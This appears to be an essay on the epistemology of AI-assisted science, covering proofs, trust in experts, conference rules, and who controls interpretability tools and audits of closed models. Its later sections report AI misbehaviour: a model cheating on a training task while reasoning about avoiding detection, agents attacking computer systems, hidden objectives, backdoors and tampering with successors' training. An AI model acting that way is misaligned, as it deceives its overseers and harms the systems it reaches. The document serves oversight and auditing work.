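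Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people find out whether something is a proof, not part of what makes it one. On this view, a computer is just another way of checking. The same year, Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker objected that the case was nothing new, because mathematicians had long relied on calculations, and even someone who calculates by hand has to assume they made no mistakes.

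These replies work well against the claim that computers changed what a proof is, but they don't help people who were disappointed that the proof taught them so little. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a formal version that a proof checker accepted, which removed most of the remaining doubt about correctness. But Thomas had called the theorem "not yet fully understood", and a formal check could not change that.

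The Riemann proof is a harder case because mathematicians are still trying to work out its strategy. Appel and Haken understood their own strategy and used the computer only to work through the cases. Reading the Riemann proof's 17 million lines at ten seconds per line would take more than five years without a break.

### Knowing something because somebody else does

People have checked very little of what they know. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, considers a person who has no evidence for a claim but has good reasons to believe that an expert does. Hardwig believed the theory of relativity, for example, without being able to read the mathematics behind it. The person's reasons are about the expert, so they don't strengthen the case for the claim itself. Hardwig argues that the belief is still rational, because otherwise people would become less rational as their culture learned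 more.

Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a particle physics paper from 1983 with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Five groups then went through 2.5 million photographs, measured 300,000 events, and found 47 of the kind they were looking for. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig thinks we can say either that a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or that only the community knows it.

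Hardwig grants that someone who can't judge the evidence may also be unable to recognise a fraud, and that asking other experts for advice only extends their dependence on experts. But people who refused to rely on experts would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs. People who do rely on experts can still reject an expert's word if they have reason to think the expert is biased or lying.

Hardwig also says that a chain of trust must end with somebody who has the evidence. In the physics experiment, someone had each piece of evidence. When an opaque model does part of the work, there may be no such person. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that existing accounts of trust between scientists don't cover AI, because they require people to take responsibility for each part of the work, and nobody can do that for a process if nobody knows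 how it works. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, agrees that science needs this kind of trust but thinks people can take responsibility for opaque systems, and points to similarities between human and AI opacity.

The comparison with people is partly fair, because scientists can't inspect a colleague's brain either. But they can question the colleague, who may lose their career for making things up. Formal proofs largely avoid the problem, because experts understand how the checking programs work. Trust in the Riemann proof ultimately rests on those experts, even though nobody has followed the proof itself.

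### When a track record is enough

In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) argue that scientists can be justified in believing a simulation's results without following its steps. They start from reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. By analogy, one good espresso might be luck, but a reliable machine will probably make the next one good too.

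Ordinary reliabilism requires only that the process is in fact reliable. Durán and Formanek's version, computational reliabilism, also asks scientists for reasons to think so. These can come from four sources:

- **Verification and validation:** whether the program correctly solves the equations it is meant to solve, and whether its results match measurements.
- **Robustness:** whether models with different structures give the same result.
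- **History:** how often similar methods have succeeded or failed.
- **Expert knowledge:** a weak source on its own, because one expert's judgement may be idiosyncratic.

Humphreys, who gave the standard definition of opacity, later objected that this approach can't handle rare but serious errors. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) discusses the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket. Its navigation software came from Ariane 4, where it had always worked. About 37 seconds after launch, the new rocket's speed produced a number too large for the software's 16-bit format. The rocket veered off course, began to break up and destroyed itself. One failure hardly changes a long record of success, but nobody would still call that software reliable.

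Durán replies that scientists can separate random errors from systematic ones by running the algorithm again under the same conditions. If a random glitch affects one run in 10,000, two independent runs would both have a glitch only once in 100 million times, so an error that appears in both is almost certainly systematic. Scientists should then check whether their reason for trusting the algorithm was inadequate, incorrect or missing. In one case, a medical system wrongly flagged a patient for drug misuse because the records listed her pets' prescriptions under her name. Nobody had made sure that the system could tell who each prescription was for.

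This explains how to revise trust after an error, but it helps less beforehand, since people may not think of the pets until the system has flagged somebody. It also assumes that scientists can run the same system again, which they can't do if a company has withdrawn the model or changed it without telling them.

### Discovery without understanding

Duede (2022) thinks philosophers are too pessimistic about opaque models because they overlook how scientists use them. Duede relies on an old distinction between the context of discovery, where someone comes up with an idea, and the context of justification, where scientists establish whether it is right.

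In one of Duede's cases, mathematicians trained a network to predict an algebraic property of knots from their geometry. The network did much better than chance, which suggested a previously unknown connection. The mathematicians worked out which measurements mattered most to the predictions and used them to form a conjecture. The conjecture was false for some knots, so they corrected it and proved the new version. The proof doesn't rely on the network, so the network's opacity is no reason to doubt the theorem. In another case, a network that predicted the locations of aftershocks led seismologists to measures of stress that they could calculate and test directly.

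This defence covers only results that people can establish without the network. If biologists rely on a predicted protein structure that nobody has measured, the prediction is their evidence. Duede can answer that the distinction at least shows which results need another reason for trust. In a separate paper, Duede argues that this reason can't simply be the kind people have for trusting instruments or experts.

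In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that whether a model helps people understand the world, as well as predict it, depends mostly on how much evidence connects the model to its subject, and less on whether people can see inside the model. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty".

In the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard, and a coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board ends up segregated. Anyone can follow the rule, but the model shows only how mild preferences could segregate a city. To explain segregation in a real city, researchers also need evidence that people there move for this reason.

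Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

- One recognises melanoma from photographs of skin. Doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is connected with cancer, so the network can add to what they understand.
- Another, called Deep Patient, predicts dozens of diseases from medical records. It seems to rely partly on which tests doctors chose to order, so it is a weaker guide to why people fall ill.
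- The third guessed which of two people on a dating site was gay, with scores of 91% for men and 83% for women when it had five photographs of each person. Its creators took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also used grooming and the style of profile pictures, so it explains nothing about the origins of sexual orientation.

Critics say that doctors who use the melanoma network get their understanding from dermatology, since they can't learn from the network why its patterns matter. Sullivan's paper replies that the network may find new visual patterns, which researchers can then investigate. *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen, 2025) questions Sullivan's comparison of the networks with simple models like Schelling's. It treats the networks as phenomenological models, which describe a pattern without representing its causes. Sullivan has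 also qualified the original view in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, which accepts that scientists need more transparency when a mistake would do more harm.

The Riemann proof shows why a secure link can't be enough, since Lean guarantees the link between proof and theorem but doesn't explain either. This fits Sullivan's view, which also requires people to know roughly how a model works.

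Other thinkers hold that understanding is itself an aim of science, so a correct result that nobody understands leaves part of the work undone. In 1994, the mathematician William Thurston wrote that the controversy over the four-colour theorem reflected a desire to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about the proof. A sceptic can reply that understanding is just a pleasant feeling, which people also get from false theories, and that patients care more about whether a drug works.

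The philosopher Henk de Regt argues that understanding is a skill. People who understand the theory of gases can tell without calculating that heating a sealed container raises the pressure, because the molecules hit the walls harder and more often. Others can test for such a skill, as the chess researchers did when they gave the grandmasters new puzzles. This is a good answer to the charge that understanding is only a feeling, but it doesn't justify withholding a working drug until somebody can explain it.

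### What each view asks of a paper

The positions suggest different rules for a paper in which a closed model did much of the work:

| What matters most | Methods section | Peer review | Replication | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyability | Every step, in a form people can check | Follow the whole argument | Go through the argument again | People who have checked every step |
| Trust in others | Who vouches for which part | Judge whether those people are competent and honest | Repeat work that looks suspicious | People who answer for each part |
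| Reliability | Model version, settings, tests and error rates | Ask whether the tests fit this use | Run the same model again, then others | People who can defend the tests |
| Independent justification | Evidence that doesn't depend on the model | Judge that evidence | Repeat the proof or experiment, not the search | People who established the result |
| Link to the subject | Evidence that the model's patterns reflect real causes | Involve experts on the subject | Test the patterns on new data | People who can defend the link |
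| Understanding | An explanation of why the result holds | Ask whether it helps with new cases | Have others apply the idea | People who can explain it |

Withdrawing a model most harms papers that rely on the model's reliability, because other scientists can no longer remeasure its error rate or test it on cases its users overlooked. Withdrawal doesn't affect a proof the model wrote in Lean, which others can still check, or an enzyme that biologists can still study in a laboratory.

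### New rules for conferences and hiring

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted experimental rules for 2027 that combine several of these demands. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says the main reason is that AI makes it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, and that people who do this probably couldn't answer questions about their work. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose how.

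Every paper also needs a video in which an author explains the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, it should last 20 to 30 minutes, and the author must be visible. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The video tests an author's understanding more directly than a written disclosure does, though the author can rehearse and takes no questions.

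The organisers also worried about volume. STOC had received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years. Submissions had just risen by 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, two similar conferences, and had tripled from 20,000 to 60,000 at the machine learning conference ICLR. The organisers thought 1,200 to 1,600 papers was a reasonable forecast for STOC, and the STOC list shows 1,665. The limit of five per author may have prevented an even larger number, but the total was still about double that of previous years. Authors will hear the decisions in February 2027, so it is too early to say whether the videos helped.

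FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, banned AI-generated text in 2026, apart from help with things like grammar. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) announces that authors may now use AI to create content if they disclose it. People remain fully responsible for the work, and an AI system can't be an author. Both conferences' rules are now close to Hardwig's view that a person has to vouch for the result.

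Hiring committees face the same problem. In *How Will We Judge?* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discusses a proposal from theory faculty. Committees would consider all of a candidate's works from before July 2026 but at most three from then on, and would test how well the candidate understands them. Huiberts says in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that many European committees already ask for just three papers. The research funders DFG in Germany and NWO in the Netherlands also judge applicants on a few publications, while the European Research Council accepts up to ten.

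A limit like this removes the reward for producing many papers, and an interview, unlike a video, lets the interviewer ask questions. But a candidate could come to understand a proof that a model wrote, so the interview wouldn't show who had the idea. Whether that matters depends on what a department wants from its researchers. *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (Harlev, 2026) urges institutions to decide now what work they want, announce their decision and reward that work.

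### Where did the model get the idea?

Two disputes in 2026 were about where an AI system's result came from. The first concerns OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of 8 September. According to Live Science, Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool during the preceding two months, but the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model.

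The second concerns the enzyme system that Anthropic's agents found in DNA databases. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told the New York Times in September that Claude was not trained on users' transcripts and that the company's biology team could not access them.

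A model's result can resemble someone's unpublished work because the model learned the idea in training, because a person steered it toward the idea with a prompt, or because it found the idea independently. The resemblance alone doesn't show which of these happened, and neither does checking that the result is correct.

Training data, prompts and access logs could settle some of these questions, but the companies hold them. Disclosure rules don't solve this, because authors can report which model they used but not what it drew on. Either company's account may be true, but outsiders can't confirm it, and Hardwig's reason for caution applies because everyone involved has an interest in getting credit.

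An independent auditor with access to the records could check whether the unpublished work was in the training data or the prompts. If it was in neither, direct copying would be much less likely. The auditor would still find it hard to rule out that somebody had heard about the work in conversation and given the model hints.

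## Who controls the tools that translate

In both disputes over credit, the companies held the records that could show where an idea came from. They also control most of what outsiders can learn about the internal states of closed models. If people can learn about a system's internal states only through a translation tool, the tool's owner has epistemic power, which is the ability to shape what other people can know, question or check. The owner then decides which questions people can ask, which answers they see, and what evidence they have to dispute those answers.

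This requires that people have no other way to learn about the model's internal states, and that a single party controls the translation. With an open model, anyone can record the activations and read them with their own tool. With a closed model, people can still observe what the model writes and does, so the owner has power only over claims that can't be settled by observing its behaviour, such as the claim that the model has no hidden aim.

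### What a translator needs

| Needed | Closed models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 | Models with published weights, such as Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) | The developer | Anyone who downloads them |
| Activations | The developer, and outsiders it lets in | Anyone who runs the model |
| Computing power | The developer | Many universities and companies for medium-sized models, far fewer for the largest |
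| Training data | The developer | Usually only the developer |
| Skill | Interpretability researchers, many of whom work for developers | The same researchers, plus anyone who can use a released tool |

Computing power is a fairly small obstacle for a model the size of Gemma 3 27B. The main training of its NLA used 576 chip-hours, which would cost about $1,700 at $3 per chip-hour, not counting the warm start, failed attempts or staff. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the cost may be prohibitive for the largest models.

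Training data is harder to get. Without it, researchers can find out what a model represents, but often not why. Anthropic could trace Claude's replies in Russian to faulty training examples because it had the examples. Ai2, a non-profit institute, publishes its training data as well as its weights. It reported in September 2026 that Goodfire had used its materials to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and test fixes that kept the model's other improvements.

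### Why auditors want more than outputs

In January 2024, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only send prompts and read answers will miss problems. Auditors with access to the weights and activations can search for harmful prompts more efficiently and examine the internal states behind an answer. They can also train the model a little further to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show. The researchers also asked for access to documents, training data and the developer's test results. They suggested protecting trade secrets by having auditors work on the developer's premises or use an interface that runs their analyses without releasing the weights.

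Outside testers continued to work mostly on nearly finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack OpenAI's autonomous systems made that year on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a model internally long before release, and a misaligned model could use that time to tamper with the training of its successor. Other risks depend as much on the company as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every use and how staff respond to warnings.

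Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, therefore wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. It has a stake in this because it was preparing to do the work itself, but its point about timing holds no matter who does the testing.

### Who examined closed models in 2026

Developers mostly examined their own models. Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team also helps to investigate incidents in which Claude attacked real computer systems, and to explain the causes to the public. In those cases, the same company built the model and the tool and wrote the account of what went wrong.

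OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their tasks differ a good deal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of them, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the others:

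| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks, without payment |
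| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

Many safety researchers thought this fell well short of Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and none could read the company's Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees that the programme falls short of the promise but welcomes it because nobody forced OpenAI to start it.

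Goodfire matters most here, because its task centres on reading internal states. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. Goodfire reportedly turned down the acquisition because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. Goodfire's *announcing our 50m series a* lists Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, among its investors.

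None of this is evidence that Goodfire's findings are biased. But if OpenAI had bought it, other developers and the public would have lost one of the few independent companies that can read a large model's internal states.

Governments have some access too. The UK AI Security Institute gets models before release, but early access to a model does not necessarily include access to its activations. The Institute's tests of unwritten reasoning and sandbox escapes needed only what the models wrote and did.

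The European Commission has stronger legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance or if the Commission is investigating systemic risks. It can request access through an interface or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

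The article doesn't mention weights or activations. A broad reading would include both, because source code shows how a network does its arithmetic but not what it has learned, and "technical means" could easily cover recording activations. A developer could argue for a narrower reading, and the courts would have to decide. The act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. Even if the Commission got the activations, it would need people who could build a translator, or it would have to use the developer's.

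### Deciding what to examine

Goodfire's *our approach to safety*, from around the end of 2024, explains that the company removed some features from its interpretability tool, including those associated with dangerous content and malicious behaviour. Safety researchers could request access to them, and Goodfire decided who got it. The company wanted to prevent misuse, which is reasonable because the tool can also change how a model behaves. But features for malicious behaviour are among those an auditor most needs.

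The choice of layer can also hide something by accident. The later-layer NLA for Claude Haiku 3.5 never mentioned reward models, so an auditor who had received only that NLA would have had no sign that anything was missing.

Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access as its work proceeds, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, so readers will at least know which conclusions to treat with caution.

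### Deciding which words describe a state

The developer of an NLA influences how it describes things, because the warm start trains it to imitate summaries written by the developer's own model. The developer prompted that model to describe the four or five features most useful for predicting the next words. That is a sensible place to start, but an auditor may care about a state that has little effect on the next few words, such as a long-term aim.

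Šekrst and Geld raise a related problem with the words models use to describe themselves. They cite research that traced this language through successive stages of training and found that it came from the training, not from the models reading their own states. A verbalizer starts as a copy of a model with that training, so it may describe any state in the same terms.

For example, Anthropic quotes an NLA description from the blackmail test: "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The wording suggests someone suspicious. A verbalizer whose warm start used drier prose might have written that the text resembles an invented dilemma, which suggests only that the model recognised a genre. The reconstructor might rebuild the activation about equally well from either description, but a reader would probably draw different conclusions from them.

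Zhang and Turner demonstrated this influence in an experiment with an implausible warm start. Nobody has shown that a developer chose a vocabulary to make its model look safer, or measured how much the vocabulary affects people's judgement of a model. That effect would be easy to test by giving two groups of readers descriptions of the same activations, with a different NLA for each group.

### Deciding what to publish

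Transluce has accepted limits on what it can publish about its assessment of OpenAI. OpenAI will see the report before release and can request the removal of trade secrets and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The terms for Apollo Research, which Mowshowitz quotes, allow OpenAI to request the removal of confidential evidence, but an unfavourable finding isn't a sufficient reason. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

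Transluce's six weeks begin in early December, so outsiders can't yet tell whether these limits will keep an important finding from the public. The right to report refusals should help, because a reader who knows that OpenAI removed the evidence for a claim can give that claim less weight.

Anthropic also decides which translations of Claude to release, and some that it has released are unflattering. For example, it disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview had cheated on a training task and that NLA descriptions showed the model thinking about how to avoid detection. This suggests that Anthropic doesn't release only good news, but outsiders can't tell from a few examples how many others there are.

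### Treating a translation as testimony

People may also trust a translation more than they should. Anthropic told the public that activations "encode Claude's thoughts" and that its method speaks for itself, "literally". Šekrst and Geld point out that news outlets then reported that NLAs revealed the real thoughts of AI models. The technical paper is worded more carefully, and even the announcement warns that the descriptions can be wrong. But many policymakers will read only the announcement or the news.

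Šekrst and Geld explain the mistake by comparing a translation with ordinary testimony. If someone says cilantro tastes like soap to them, other people can't check this but believe it, because people are generally reliable about how things taste to them. If the speaker adds that this is why they left the restaurant early, that is a claim about causes, which people often get wrong while sounding just as sure. An NLA's claims about why a model acted are also about causes, and the verbalizer has no record of being reliable about them.

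On this account, a system's report about itself counts as evidence only if an internal state caused the report and the report is about that state. An NLA meets the first condition because the activation causes its description. Smoke meets it too, since fire causes smoke, but unlike smoke, the description makes a claim that could be true or false. The reconstruction score can't establish that the claim is true.

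They fear that a regulator will treat a description as reliable evidence, or the absence of one as proof that nothing is wrong. The exaggerated news reports have already appeared, but no regulator has yet made either mistake.

Exoneration would be the worse mistake. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that an investigation with an NLA would find it 15% of the time. That was the best rate Anthropic reported for auditors without the training data in its Haiku test. If the investigation never raises a false alarm, the chance of a hidden objective after a clean result is:

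(0.10 × 0.85) ÷ (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) ≈ 0.086, or 8.6%

The clean result has barely changed anything, and such a result could mean even less for information that a model may be unable to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model behave differently. The model may be unable to describe its trigger even though other interpretability methods can detect it.

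### Reasons to worry less

Translation tools can also give more people the power to understand AI models. People need training to interpret sparse autoencoder features and diagrams of a model's computation, but an NLA produces descriptions in plain English. A journalist or a civil servant can read these and notice when one contradicts the conversation it came from. AI agents can search and summarise thousands of descriptions, although readers then have to trust the agents.

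No company has a monopoly on the method either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar design in 2023, and that Chalnev independently developed a closely related one while they were working on theirs. Anthropic released its training code and NLAs for several open models, and anyone can try the NLAs on Neuronpedia. Ayonrinde and Lindsey also released the code for their improved lens, along with ready-made lenses and a demonstration on an open Qwen model.

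The company made it easy for outsiders to measure how often its tool is wrong, which it probably wouldn't have done if it were trying to control what people believe. Independent reconstructors provide another check. In Dingeto's story models, one exposed private codes that the original reconstructor had concealed.

This resolves most of the worry for open models but much less of it for closed ones, because an independent check on Claude requires access to its activations. In the companies' defense, outsiders knew even less before these tools existed, and the inequality comes from closed weights rather than from translation. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If this continues, more of the evidence about a closed model will be in activations that only its developer can read.

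### What each remedy would fix

| Remedy | What it would fix | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Rival translators | Dependence on one maker's vocabulary | Mistakes that the rivals share |
| Access for outside researchers | The developer's control over what people examine | Limits on scope and publication, if the developer sets them |
| Published error rates | Readers' excessive trust in fluent descriptions | Claims about motives, which nobody can score directly |
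| Required interventions | Unsupported claims about what a state does | Aims that affect behaviour only in rare circumstances |

Access to activations should come first, because outsiders need them to build a rival translator or run their own interventions. The developer could provide this access without handing over the weights, by letting two teams work on its premises with the same activations. Each team could train an NLA from its own warm start. A theme that appeared in both sets of descriptions would be less likely to come from one team's vocabulary. The teams could still share mistakes, since both NLAs would start as copies of the same model, but readers would know to distrust the claims on which they disagreed.

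Outside researchers also need terms that the developer can't change alone. Transluce will document its working conditions under a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, which will make restrictions visible. It can also take disputes to the board's safety committee, but that committee belongs to the organisation Transluce is assessing. A regulator with the power to fine would be more independent.

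The easiest remedy is for developers to publish error rates, which they could do without revealing any secrets. Šekrst and Geld want the rate of false claims published. Developers should also publish how often the tool misses objectives planted in test models, because readers need that rate to judge how far to trust a clean result. Even this rate may make the tool look better than it is, since real objectives could be harder to find than planted ones.

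Interventions take more resources, so Šekrst and Geld would adjust the requirement to the stakes. Someone who is just looking for ideas may need only a published error rate and a clear label on untested claims. In an audit, a claim about what a state does should pass an intervention test before it enters the record. A developer that chooses which claims to test can choose those it expects to pass, so an outside auditor could instead draw twenty at random and watch the developer's staff run the tests.
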